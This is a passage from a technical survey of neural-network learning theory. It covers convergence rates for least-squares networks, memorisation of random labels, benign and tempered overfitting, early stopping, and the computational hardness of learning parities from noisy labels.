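The network may have many more weights than there are samples, provided that most of them are zero. For one input, $s=1$ and a million samples, the theorem requires at least 40 layers. A fully connected network of that depth with 100 neurons per layer has about 400,000 weights, but the theorem allows only about 1,400 of them to be nonzero, ignoring constants.

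The mean-square error of the best-fitting network in this class is at most a constant times $\phi_N\,\ell\log^2N$. In the example, $\phi_N=0.0001$ and $\ell\log^2N$ is about 7,600, so their product is 0.76, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. With a billion samples the product is about 0.026. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the extra factor is probably an artefact of the proof, and did not try to make the constants small. The bound on the number of weights in the approximation step contains the factor $141(d+s+1)^{d+3}$, which is about $10^{16}$ for ten inputs and $s=1$.

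The minimax rate also implies a lower bound on network size. If far fewer than $\varepsilon^{-d/s}/(\ell\log(1/\varepsilon))$ nonzero weights were enough for a uniform error of $\varepsilon$, least squares would learn faster than the minimax rate, which is impossible.

### Targets built from functions of few variables

*Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) notes that least-squares networks match Stone's rate in several later analyses, but that without further assumptions the curse of dimensionality remains. Schmidt-Hieber's main theorem makes such an assumption. It concerns targets that are compositions of simpler functions,

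$$f=g_q\circ g_{q-1}\circ\dots\circ g_0 ,$$

where each output of $g_i$ depends on at most $t_i$ variables and has smoothness $s_i$. The rate becomes

$$\phi_N=\max_i N^{-2s_i^*/(2s_i^*+t_i)},\qquad s_i^*=s_i\prod_{k>i}\min(s_k,1).$$

The overall rate is that of the slowest stage, with $t_i$ in place of $d$. The product accounts for how later stages change an error made at stage $i$. A Lipschitz stage magnifies an error by at most a constant factor, while a square root can turn an error of 0.0001 into 0.01. A rough later stage therefore lowers the effective smoothness of the earlier ones.

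A sum of ten one-variable functions, $f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_{10}(x_{10})$, has two stages. The one-variable functions have $t_0=1$. The addition has $t_1=10$, but it is infinitely smooth, so it does not slow the rate, which is the same as for a single input. The same holds for products of one-variable functions, including the products that Barron expected to need more layers. A tree that combines two numbers at a time with Lipschitz functions has $t_i=2$ at every stage.

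With all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored, the rates compare as follows.

| Target | Mean-square error | RMS error at $N=10^6$ | Samples for an RMS error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, one input | $N^{-2/3}$ | 0.01 | $10^6$ |
| Lipschitz, ten inputs | $N^{-1/6}$ | 0.32 | $10^{24}$ |
| Ten inputs, smoothness $s=10$ | $N^{-2/3}$ | 0.01 | $10^6$ |
| Sum of ten Lipschitz one-variable functions | $N^{-2/3}$ | 0.01 | $10^6$ |
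| Tree of Lipschitz two-variable functions, ten inputs | $N^{-1/2}$ | 0.03 | $10^8$ |

Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no method can achieve a faster rate than $\phi_N$ on these compositions, provided no stage depends on more variables than any earlier stage supplies.

Not every method can use the structure. For $f(x)=h(x_1+\dots+x_d)$ with a Lipschitz $h$, the network rate is $N^{-2/3}$ up to logarithms, whatever $d$ is, because a neuron can compute the sum $x_1+\dots+x_d$ directly. A wavelet estimator writes $f$ as a sum of fixed, localised functions and estimates each coefficient from the data. Each estimated coefficient adds an error of at least $1/N$, and each omitted one adds its own square. For suitable $h$, about $N^{d/(2+d)}$ coefficients have squares of about $1/N$, so the mean-square error is at least of order $N^{-2/(2+d)}$, which is the rate for Lipschitz functions without this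 structure.

Fitting the network does not require knowing the composition, but the right number of nonzero weights depends on $\phi_N$, and so on the unknown structure. Schmidt-Hieber expects that a suitable penalty on the number of nonzero weights would select this number automatically, and leaves weight decay, the penalty practitioners use, to later work. The theorem cannot establish whether a real target has such a composition, which is an empirical question.

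### How close training must come to the minimum

Most of these results concern the empirical risk minimiser. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem also covers networks that miss the minimum, and measures the miss by the optimisation gap $\Delta_N$, which is the optimisation error $O$ averaged over samples. The condition is

$$\Delta_N\le C\,\phi_N\,\ell\,\log^2N ,$$

where $C$ is here a constant that does not depend on $N$. If the condition holds, the mean-square error is at most $C'\phi_N\,\ell\log^2N$ for another constant $C'$. If the gap is larger, the mean-square error lies between $\Delta_N/C'$ and $C'\Delta_N$.

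Because of the lower bound, a better proof could not remove the condition. A network very close to $f$ has nearly the same training error as $f$, and the training error of $f$ exceeds the smallest in the class by little more than the estimation error. A network with a large gap between its training error and the smallest therefore cannot be close to $f$.

In the one-input example, the training error of a good fit is about 1, the noise variance. Ignoring logarithms and constants, training must come within 0.0001 of the minimum error. The minimum is over all networks with the permitted number of nonzero weights, so reaching it means choosing which 1,400 of the 400,000 weights should be nonzero. Ordinary gradient descent does not search over such choices. Schmidt-Hieber cites a heuristic argument, based on a comparison with models of disordered magnets, that most local minima lie in a narrow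 band above the global one, but nobody had made it rigorous for these networks.

Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *When is Fine-Tuning Scalable?*, add that the condition is hard to check even after training, because the smallest possible training error is unknown. The exception is a network that fits every label exactly, because training error cannot be negative. But a class that can fit any $N$ labels is so flexible that its estimation term no longer shrinks, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kratsios and colleagues also show that the training error of even a single attention head is not convex and violates the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which gradient descent can reach the minimum without convexity.

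The guarantee also bounds only the average error over inputs, so the trained network could still have a narrow spike like the one described earlier. For some compositions, the best possible rate for the uniform error is slower by a power of $N$.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Several results from 2025 and 2026 remove some of these restrictions. One is sparsity, which practical networks rarely have because few of their weights are exactly zero. Jiao and colleagues describe an analysis that limits the size of the weights instead of their number. It takes the largest row sum of absolute values in each weight matrix and bounds the product of these values over the layers. Splitting a hidden neuron into two copies, each with half the output weight, adds weights but changes neither the function nor this product. For ReLU regression, the estimation bound does not depend on width, although a factor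 for depth remains. This allows networks with more weights than samples, but the analysis covers only approximation and estimation error, so it still assumes that training finds the minimiser.

Kohler (2025), *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, analyses a deep network estimate with logistic activations and many more weights than samples, in which gradient descent learns all the weights. The paper shows that the estimate converges at a nearly optimal rate for targets of a given smoothness, without assuming that training finds the empirical risk minimiser. This removes the most serious limitation of Schmidt-Hieber's theorem for this particular design. The rate still depends on the full input dimension, because the result assumes smoothness but no compositional structure. With ten inputs and a million samples, the RMS error for Lipschitz targets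 is still about 0.3.

Noise with heavy tails, in which very large errors are not rare, is harder to handle. The counting argument above relies on the probability $e^{-N\delta^2/(8\sigma^2)}$. With heavy tails this probability can fall much more slowly as $N$ grows, so the number of candidates $K$ can no longer be ignored. A single label that is off by 1,000 moves the average of 100 labels by 10. A loss that grows only linearly for large errors limits the effect of such labels. The result on noise-resistant fitting in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* requires training to end close to the minimum of the loss, though not exactly at it.

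*Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (Ghosh, Bose and Das, 2025) proves a counterpart of White's theorem for transformers fitted by least-squares regression. The error bound falls as $t^{-1/(2d)}$, where $t$ is the number of input tokens and $d$ is the dimension of each. With $d=10$, halving the bound takes about a million times as many tokens. The theorem assumes that the fitted transformer exactly minimises the training error, and leaves open whether a training algorithm can find that minimiser.

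Kratsios and colleagues use a different training algorithm, one that does not rely on the minimiser. Their model is a single attention head. Like the one in Liu and colleagues' construction, it averages stored values, giving most weight to those whose keys lie nearest the input. The algorithm first averages the labels near selected anchor points, which removes most of the noise, and then writes the results into the keys and values. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under some Gaussian distribution.

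For an $L$-Lipschitz target and uniformly distributed inputs, the average error is at most of order $L\sqrt d/q$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, given a number of samples of order

$$\Big(q^d+\frac{\sigma^2q^{d+2}}{L^2}\Big)\log\frac{q^d}{\delta}$$

for a target with one output. Here $q$ sets the resolution, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. For $L=\sigma=1$, ten inputs and $q=100$, the second term in the bracket is $10^{24}$, the same number as in the calculation for least squares. The result holds for the $L^p$ error with any finite $p$, but not for the uniform error. It shows that an explicit algorithm can set the weights of an attention head from noisy data at nearly the minimax rate. It does not show that gradient descent would find those weights, because the procedure is closer to the staircase of averages than to the way people train transformers.

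## Networks that fit random labels exactly

The least-squares theorems limit the network class so that it cannot fit much of the noise. Networks used in practice often have many more weights than training examples, and nothing prevents them from fitting noise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random class, and trained standard image classifiers on the result without changing any settings.

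| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

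Random labels contain nothing to learn, so test accuracy is at the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Surprisingly, networks can still fit the training labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy. Networks even fitted the labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random pixels.

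They also corrupted only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as they corrupted more labels. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) finds the same pattern with ResNet18, a more recent architecture. Inception still reached 100% training accuracy on random labels with weight decay, which penalises large weights, although AlexNet failed to converge.

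These results are a problem for any explanation of good test performance that rests on the size of the network class alone. With random labels, the gap between Inception's training and test error is 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the class and the number of samples has to allow for that gap, so it is too loose to be useful for the true labels, where the gap is 14 points. Nor can the explanation be that training effectively searches only a small set of simple functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, such a set would have left a high training error on random labels, and the error was nearly zero. A successful explanation therefore has to take the data into account.

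### How few weights are enough

Hornik and colleagues had already shown that $N$ hidden neurons can match any labels on $N$ distinct inputs. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs only $2N+d$ weights for this. All $N$ neurons share one weight vector $a$, which turns each input into a single number $a\cdot X_i$. Choose $a$ so that these numbers are all different, and sort them. Then give the neurons thresholds $b_1<a\cdot X_1<b_2<a\cdot X_2<\dots$ and let

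$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\max(0,\,a\cdot x-b_j).$$

Neuron $j$ outputs 0 at every sample before the $j$-th, so one can set the output weights one at a time from left to right. Suppose the sorted numbers are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. Fitting the first label requires $0.5w_1=1$, so $w_1=2$. At the second sample the first neuron contributes 3, so $w_2=-6$ brings the sum to 0. Fitting the third label then requires $w_3=10$.

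Each cropped CIFAR-10 image has $d=2{,}352$ numbers, so 102,352 weights can match any 50,000 values. All four networks in the table have more than ten times that many weights.

Networks can fit noise because of their expressive power, which later experiments measured in bits. A random choice among ten classes takes 3.3 bits to store, so the random CIFAR-10 labels take about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per weight of the small Inception network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that transformers trained on random labels stored about 0.78 bits per weight, and *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight for language models trained on random sequences. The architectures and methods differ, but by either figure the random labels would use only a small fraction of the capacity of a network this size.

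### Exact fits rule out uniform recovery

If a network $g$ fits every noisy label exactly, then $g(X_i)=Y_i=f(X_i)+\xi_i$ at every training input. It is therefore wrong there by exactly the noise in that label, and

$$\sup_x|g(x)-f(x)|\;\ge\;\max_i|g(X_i)-f(X_i)|\;=\;\max_i|\xi_i| .$$

The argument doesn't depend on the architecture or the training algorithm. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.5$, the largest noise value is typically about 2 for $N=10{,}000$ samples and about 2.5 for a million, and it keeps growing roughly like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. More data therefore makes the guaranteed error larger. Fitting every label to within $\eta$ instead of exactly lowers the guaranteed error by only $\eta$.

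The same holds for yes-or-no labels, where $f(x)$ is the probability of a "yes". If noise flips 10% of otherwise certain labels, $f$ is 0.9 or 0.1 everywhere, and a network that reproduces a flipped label misses $f$ by 0.9 at that input. The argument does not apply to the attention head of Kratsios and colleagues, because their algorithm averages the noisy labels before storing them.

A network that interpolates the labels must also be steep. With one input and 10,000 samples, neighbouring inputs are about 0.0001 apart, and their noise values differ by 0.56 on average. A function that passes through both labels needs a slope in the thousands. The slope of the target, $\sin(2\pi x)$, never exceeds 6.3, so a network with a Lipschitz bound near that value could not fit the labels exactly.

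### Why the average error can stay small

The mean-square error can still be small if the network returns to $f$ quickly on either side of each training input, as with the single narrow spike described earlier. Suppose $g$ equals $f$ except for a triangular spike of height $\xi_i$ and base width $w$ at each of $N$ inputs in $[0,1]$. If the spikes don't overlap, they add about $N\sigma^2w/3$ to the mean-square error. For $N=10{,}000$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $w=10^{-6}$, they add 0.0008, which is an RMS error of 0.03, while the uniform error is still about 2.

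If straight lines join neighbouring labels instead, the error between two samples is a weighted average of their noise values. Its mean square is $2\sigma^2/3$, so the RMS error is about 0.41, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify methods by how their expected test error changes as $N$ grows. Overfitting is benign if the error falls to the best possible value, which is $\sigma^2$ in regression. It is tempered if the error settles at a finite value above that, and catastrophic if the error grows without limit. In classification with $K$ equally common classes, overfitting is catastrophic if the error approaches $1-1/K$, the error rate of random guessing. The narrow spikes are benign if $w$ shrinks faster than $1/N$, and the straight lines are tempered.

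**Benign overfitting.** Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved that it occurs in linear regression with far more weights than samples. Many weight vectors then fit every label, and the theorem concerns the shortest. Suppose the inputs vary strongly in $k$ directions and weakly, with equal variance $v$, in $p$ others. Up to constants, the noise adds

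$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k}{N}+\frac{N}{p}\Big)$$

to the mean-square error. The first term is the usual cost of estimating $k$ numbers. The second is the cost of hiding the noise in the weak directions. In those directions each sample is a vector of squared length about $pv$, nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other samples. Adding $\xi_i/(pv)$ times this vector to the weights fits the noise in label $i$ and hardly affects the other labels. A new input overlaps with each stored vector by a random amount of variance $pv^2$, so $N$ stored errors disturb its prediction by a variance of $N\sigma^2\cdot pv^2/(pv)^2=\sigma^2N/p$. With $N=10{,}000$, $k=10$ and ten million weak directions, the two terms add up to $0.002\,\sigma^2$.

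The weak directions must also have a small total variance compared with $N$, or the estimate of the true weights gets worse. These conditions are narrow when the input distribution is fixed and infinite-dimensional. For example, if the variance in the $k$-th direction falls like $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) reports that the shortest interpolating solution generally does not reach the best possible error when the true relation is not linear.

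In a fixed number of dimensions, benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy labels and still predicts well, requires spikes in the fitted function. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) studied kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs and describes very wide networks in one regime of training. They proved that a function keeps a mean-square error of at least a constant times the noise variance $\sigma^2$ if its training error is a fixed fraction below $\sigma^2$ and its derivatives are not much larger than the smoothest exact fit requires. The result applies to very wide ReLU networks in that regime. Adding tiny, rapid oscillations to the ReLU lets a network fit the noise with spikes, and small networks trained this way generalised well while fitting every label.

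**Tempered overfitting.** Mallinar and colleagues derived a formula for the test error of kernel regression without any penalty on the weights. A kernel's eigenvalues measure how readily it fits smooth patterns compared with rapidly varying ones. If the $i$-th eigenvalue falls like $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, the test error tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For very wide ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, $\alpha=(d+1)/d$, so the excess over the best possible error is $\sigma^2/d$. The derivation treats the kernel's components as Gaussian random variables, so the constant is only approximate. For one input the formula gives an excess of $\sigma^2$, but the Laplace kernel, which has the same exponent, approaches straight-line interpolation, whose excess is $2\sigma^2/3$.

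Mallinar and colleagues trained Wide ResNets to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. The test error on clean labels grew with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as they added data. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered overfitting for the smallest deep network that fits noisy yes-or-no labels. If a small network generates the true labels and 10% are flipped, about $0.47N$ one-bit weights are enough to fit all $N$ labels exactly, because the flips contain about $0.47N$ bits of information.

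**Catastrophic overfitting.** Under the same theory, kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty overfits catastrophically. The kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of $i$, so it has almost no rapidly varying components to form narrow spikes. To fit noisy labels exactly, the regression must combine smooth functions with huge coefficients, and the result swings widely between the samples. Polynomials of degree $N-1$ fail for the same reason.

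Whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic can depend on how one measures the error. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) analyses the exact fit with the smallest weights for networks with one input and one hidden layer. Its overfitting is tempered for the average absolute error but catastrophic for the mean-square error, which gives more weight to rare large errors.

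### Stopping before the noise is fitted

Early stopping means ending training before the network has fitted the noise. In linear and kernel regression, gradient descent fits a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by time $t$. At $t=5$ it has fitted 99% of a pattern with $\lambda=1$ but 0.5% of one with $\lambda=0.001$. If the target lies mostly in the patterns with large eigenvalues, stopping then fits most of the target and leaves out most of the noise.

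Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, proved a guarantee for gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Training changes only the weights inside the neurons, and the output weights are fixed random signs. The inputs are bounded, the labels are yes or no with any amount of noise, and the loss is the standard logistic loss. The width and the number of steps must grow with $N$ at prescribed rates, and the algorithm returns the network with the smallest training loss reached during training. With probability 1, as $N$ grows, the classification error tends to the best possible and the predicted probability of a "yes" tends to the true one in mean square.

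This is a full learning guarantee, but the sizes it prescribes are far from those used in practice. With the theorem's free parameter in the middle of its range and $N=10{,}000$, the algorithm takes 12 steps on a network about $5\times10^{26}$ neurons wide. The weights stay near their random starting values throughout. The theorem does not cover the uniform error.

Ji and colleagues showed that with one input, any rule that fits every label and does not change its answer between neighbours with equal labels has an error that stays a fixed distance from the best possible. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, both labels are flipped in 4% of neighbouring pairs, and the rule gets the whole interval between them wrong. Ji and colleagues did not prove, however, that early stopping is necessary for their networks. Exact fits can do much more harm with linear classifiers. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini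 (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, proved that early-stopped gradient descent reaches the minimax rate on two overlapping Gaussian clusters with flipped labels, for a broad range of cluster shapes, while exact fits can need exponentially more samples.

Their theorem assumes that the right stopping time is given. In practice, people choose it by watching the error on held-out data, where label noise adds the same $\sigma^2$ to every network's error. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), fully connected networks trained on corrupted labels lost 12 to 66 percentage points of test accuracy when training ran to the final epoch or until the loss levelled off.

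Large networks do not always need early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 photographs of cars with random cat or dog labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after they had fitted every random label. The same pattern appeared when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars, whose random labels could be unusually harmless because cars are easy to tell from pets.

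Their theory explains how this can happen in kernel regression with many input dimensions. Two random inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so the nonlinear part of the kernel is close to zero except between an input and itself. It can fit the label at one input without changing the prediction anywhere else, much as a narrow spike does. At new inputs, the exact fit predicts like linear regression with a penalty on large weights, where the penalty is the ratio $b$ of the nonlinear part to the linear part. If $b$ is too small, the linear part fits noise and stopping early helps. If $b$ is too large, the test error falls until the end of training, but the model still underfits. At the best value of $b$, the exact fit has a lower test error than any other combination of stopping time and kernel in the family. How deep networks come to behave this way is an open question.

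### Wrong labels in transformers

Theorems on benign overfitting in transformers so far concern very small models. Magen, Shang and colleagues proved in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (2024) that a single attention head can fit noisy labels and still predict nearly optimally after two steps of gradient descent. This requires the tokens that carry the class to be large enough compared with those that carry noise. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives a similar result for a two-layer transformer with flipped labels. The model learns the signal and training converges when the signal is strong, but the model learns the noise and training diverges when the signal is weak.

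In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers, and tracked the first digit of each answer. The model ended with nearly perfect accuracy on new problems and also reproduced the 2,000 wrong answers. By step 4,000 it gave the correct answer even to the wrongly labelled problems, and it began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000. At the end of training, its middle layers still contained the correct digit for about half of these problems, and the last layer replaced it. The numbers ran from 1,000 to 4,999, so the 2,000 memorised errors make up about 0.01% of the 16 million possible problems. The average error is tiny, but the model is certain to be wrong on these known inputs, as any model that fits the wrong labels exactly must be.

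That order of events favours early stopping, but Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in the first steps of training. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 113, with up to 80% wrong labels, using the whole training set for every step. Accuracy rose earlier on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, as it also did on images of handwritten digits. Liu and Lu attribute this to each wrong label having a stronger effect on the weights early in training.

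The networks nevertheless learned the rule. In this task, correct solutions use neurons whose weights vary periodically with the numbers being added. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, and test accuracy became nearly perfect even for a network trained with 80% of its labels wrong. This method requires knowing that the solution is periodic. When they instead selected whole neurons by a score that requires no knowledge of the task, the improvement was much smaller, because the rule and the memorised errors share many neurons.

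## Learning parity from flipped labels

Liu and Lu's networks learned to add two inputs modulo 113 although most of their training labels were wrong. A similar problem with 100 inputs is much harder to learn. The input $x$ is a list of $d=100$ random bits, and the target $f(x)$ is the sum modulo 2 of the bits in an unknown subset $S$. Noise flips each label with probability 0.1. A small network can compute $f$ exactly, and a few hundred samples are enough to identify $S$, so the remaining difficulty is computational.

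### A network and enough data

Let $t$ be the number of ones among the bits in $S$, which a neuron can compute as a weighted sum. The function

$$g(x)=\max(0,t)-2\max(0,t-1)+2\max(0,t-2)-\dots,$$

with one term for each bit in $S$, climbs from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and climbs again. It equals 1 at every odd $t$ and 0 at every even $t$, so one hidden layer of at most 100 ReLU neurons computes the parity without error. The sawtooth that Yarotsky used for squaring does the same with 14 neurons in seven layers, if its input is $t/128$.

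There are $2^{100}$ subsets, so identifying one takes 100 bits of information. A label that noise flips with probability 0.1 carries at most

$$1-0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1}-0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9}\approx 0.531$$

bits, which means that no method can reliably identify $S$ from fewer than about 188 samples. Choosing the subset that agrees with the most labels comes close to this limit. It finds $S$ about 60% of the time with 190 samples and about 99% of the time with 250. With 250 samples, $S$ agrees with about 225 labels and a typical wrong subset with about 125, a gap wide enough to make up for the huge number of wrong subsets. These figures are for a learner who knows that the target is a parity.

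The direct way to find the best subset is to try them all, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion subsets per second. If $S$ were known to contain only three bits, there would be just 161,700 candidates, so the difficulty comes from large subsets.

### Elimination

With clean labels, Gaussian elimination finds $S$ much faster. Each sample is a linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknown bits, which indicate whether each input bit is in $S$. Adding two samples modulo 2 therefore gives another valid sample. For example, if two inputs differ only in the seventh bit, their labels differ exactly when that bit is in $S$. Solving the system takes roughly a million bit operations, and 110 random samples determine $S$ with probability above 99.9%.

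Flipped labels ruin this method because elimination adds many labels together. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, prove that if noise flips each label with probability $\eta$, the sum of $k$ labels is correct with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2\eta)^k .$$

If each label is flipped independently with probability $\eta=0.1$, the sum of two labels modulo 2 is correct with probability 0.82, and the sum of ten with probability 0.55. Gaussian elimination typically adds about 50 labels to determine one bit of $S$, and the result is correct with probability 0.500007.

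Although the 100-bit problem is hard for exhaustive search and for a single elimination, a laptop can solve it in minutes by repeating the elimination. Suppose 25 of 250 samples have flipped labels. About one set of 100 samples in 850,000 contains no flipped label, so one can pick sets at random, solve each one, and keep the solution that agrees with the most of the 250 labels.

Learning parity from flipped labels becomes hard as $d$ grows. With 1,000 bits, about 1,900 samples contain enough information to identify the parity, and 1,000 hidden neurons can compute it. But a random set of 1,000 samples is free of flipped labels only about once in $6\times10^{45}$ tries. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives $2^{O(\eta d)}$ as the best known running time for learning parity with noise (LPN) when samples are scarce.

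### The Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm

Blum and colleagues found a faster algorithm for large $d$, which uses far more samples than necessary so that it can add fewer of them together. For 100 bits, it draws about 5.2 million samples and divides each input into five blocks of 20 bits. It groups the samples that have the same last block, and in each group it adds one sample to all the others, which makes the last block of every sum zero. Three more rounds clear three more blocks and leave about a million sums of 16 samples each, in which only the first 20 bits can be nonzero.

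With probability of about 63%, one of these sums is the input $(1,0,\dots,0)$, and its label, if correct, shows whether the first bit is in $S$. The algorithm chooses the sums without looking at the labels, so the noise is still random and the label is correct with probability 0.514. A majority vote over many fresh batches determines whether the first bit is in $S$, and shifting the positions does the same for the other bits. Finding the whole subset takes about $10^{11}$ samples, far fewer than $2^{100}$ but far more than repeated elimination needs at this size.

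For a constant noise rate, the algorithm takes $2^{O(d/\log d)}$ time and as many samples, which is only slightly better than exponential. Ignoring constants, the exponent $d/\log_2 d$ is about $d/10$ for a thousand bits and $d/20$ for a million. Aggarwal and colleagues also list a variant by Lyubashevsky that needs only slightly more than $d$ samples, $d^{1+c}$ for some constant $c>0$, but takes $2^{O(d/\log\log d)}$ time.

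### Why averages hide the subset

Many learning algorithms use the data only through averages, such as the fraction of samples with label 1 and first bit 1. In the statistical query model, which describes these algorithms, the algorithm names a property of a labelled example and receives its average over the clean distribution, with an error of up to a tolerance $\tau$. With labels written as $+1$ and $-1$, flipping each label with probability 0.1 multiplies every correlation with the label by 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 restores it. Blum and colleagues note that any algorithm in this model therefore also works with noisy labels.

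Parity defeats such algorithms. Write the parity of the bits in $S$ as $\chi_S(x)=\pm1$. Any query with values between $-1$ and 1 has the form $a(x)+y\,b(x)$, where $y$ is the label and $|b(x)|\le1$. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[a(x)]+\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,b(x)],$$

and only the last term depends on $S$. On random inputs, any two different parities agree exactly half the time, so they are uncorrelated. Like the coordinates of a vector along perpendicular axes, the squares of these last terms, summed over all subsets, equal $\mathbb{E}[b(x)^2]$, which is at most 1. At most $1/\tau^2$ subsets can therefore move the answer by more than $\tau$. For all the others, $\mathbb{E}[a(x)]$ is an acceptable answer, and it contains no information about $S$ except that $S$ is not among those few.

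With $\tau=10^{-6}$, each query rules out at most $10^{12}$ of the $1.3\times10^{30}$ subsets, so finding $S$ with certainty takes about $10^{18}$ queries. Reaching this tolerance by averaging takes about $10^{12}$ samples. The query bound is a theorem that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about computation. Blum and colleagues extended it to queries about groups of up to $O(\log d)$ samples, which still cannot learn parities efficiently.

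Gradient descent on the squared error also uses averages. For a network $g$ and a weight $w$, the derivative of the error is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[g\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial w}\Big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial w}\Big],$$

and $S$ enters only through the last term, which is a statistical query. For a typical subset this term is about $2^{-50}$, or $10^{-15}$, of the size of $\partial g/\partial w$. Averaging over a million samples leaves a random error of about $10^{-3}$, a trillion times larger.

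A network with 100 hidden neurons has 10,200 weights, so a million training steps amount to about $10^{10}$ queries. If the derivatives lie between $-1$ and 1 and the algorithm receives them with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, training can rule out only about one subset in 100 million. The trained network will almost certainly do no better than one that always outputs ½. *The subset parity learning problem* compares this to a treasure hunt with a box that answers "warmer" or "colder", but nearly always at random.

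The bound assumes that the error in each average contains no information about $S$, as when the training procedure rounds its gradients or adds random noise to them. In a finite sample, the fluctuations around the average do contain information about $S$, and procedures that use individual samples can exploit it. Gaussian elimination uses it to learn parity from clean labels, and the Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm uses it to learn parity from noisy ones. The latter runs in polynomial time if the parity depends only on the first $O(\log d\,\log\log d)$ bits. These parities were the first example of a class that is efficiently learnable from noisy labels but not from statistical queries.

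Gradient descent can also avoid this limit if it uses one sample per step and precise arithmetic. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that it can then imitate any efficient learning algorithm, given a network designed for the purpose with suitable starting weights. Such a network can learn parities from clean labels by imitating elimination. With flipped labels, it would fail if it imitated elimination, and would have the running time of the Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm if it imitated that instead. The result doesn't show that an ordinary network with random starting weights would do any of this.

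### Fitting small networks is NP-hard

NP-hardness is a different obstacle. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold neurons and one threshold output neuron can match every label in a given training set.

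Sutherland cites a 2021 result by Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman that minimising the squared error of a single ReLU neuron is also NP-hard. As with parity, the difficulty comes from errors in the labels. If some neuron $\max(0,w\cdot x+b)$ fits every label exactly, linear programming finds one, because each positive label $Y$ gives an equation $w\cdot x+b=Y$ and each label 0 gives an inequality $w\cdot x+b\le0$. If the labels contain errors, it is no longer clear which inputs the neuron should map to 0.

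These theorems concern the worst possible training set and the best fit by a network of a prescribed size. So they don't show that typical noisy samples are hard to fit, or contradict guarantees for gradient descent on much wider networks, like that of Ji and colleagues. Noisy parity is closer to the learning setting because its inputs, subset and label flips are all random.

### Hardness assumptions in 2026

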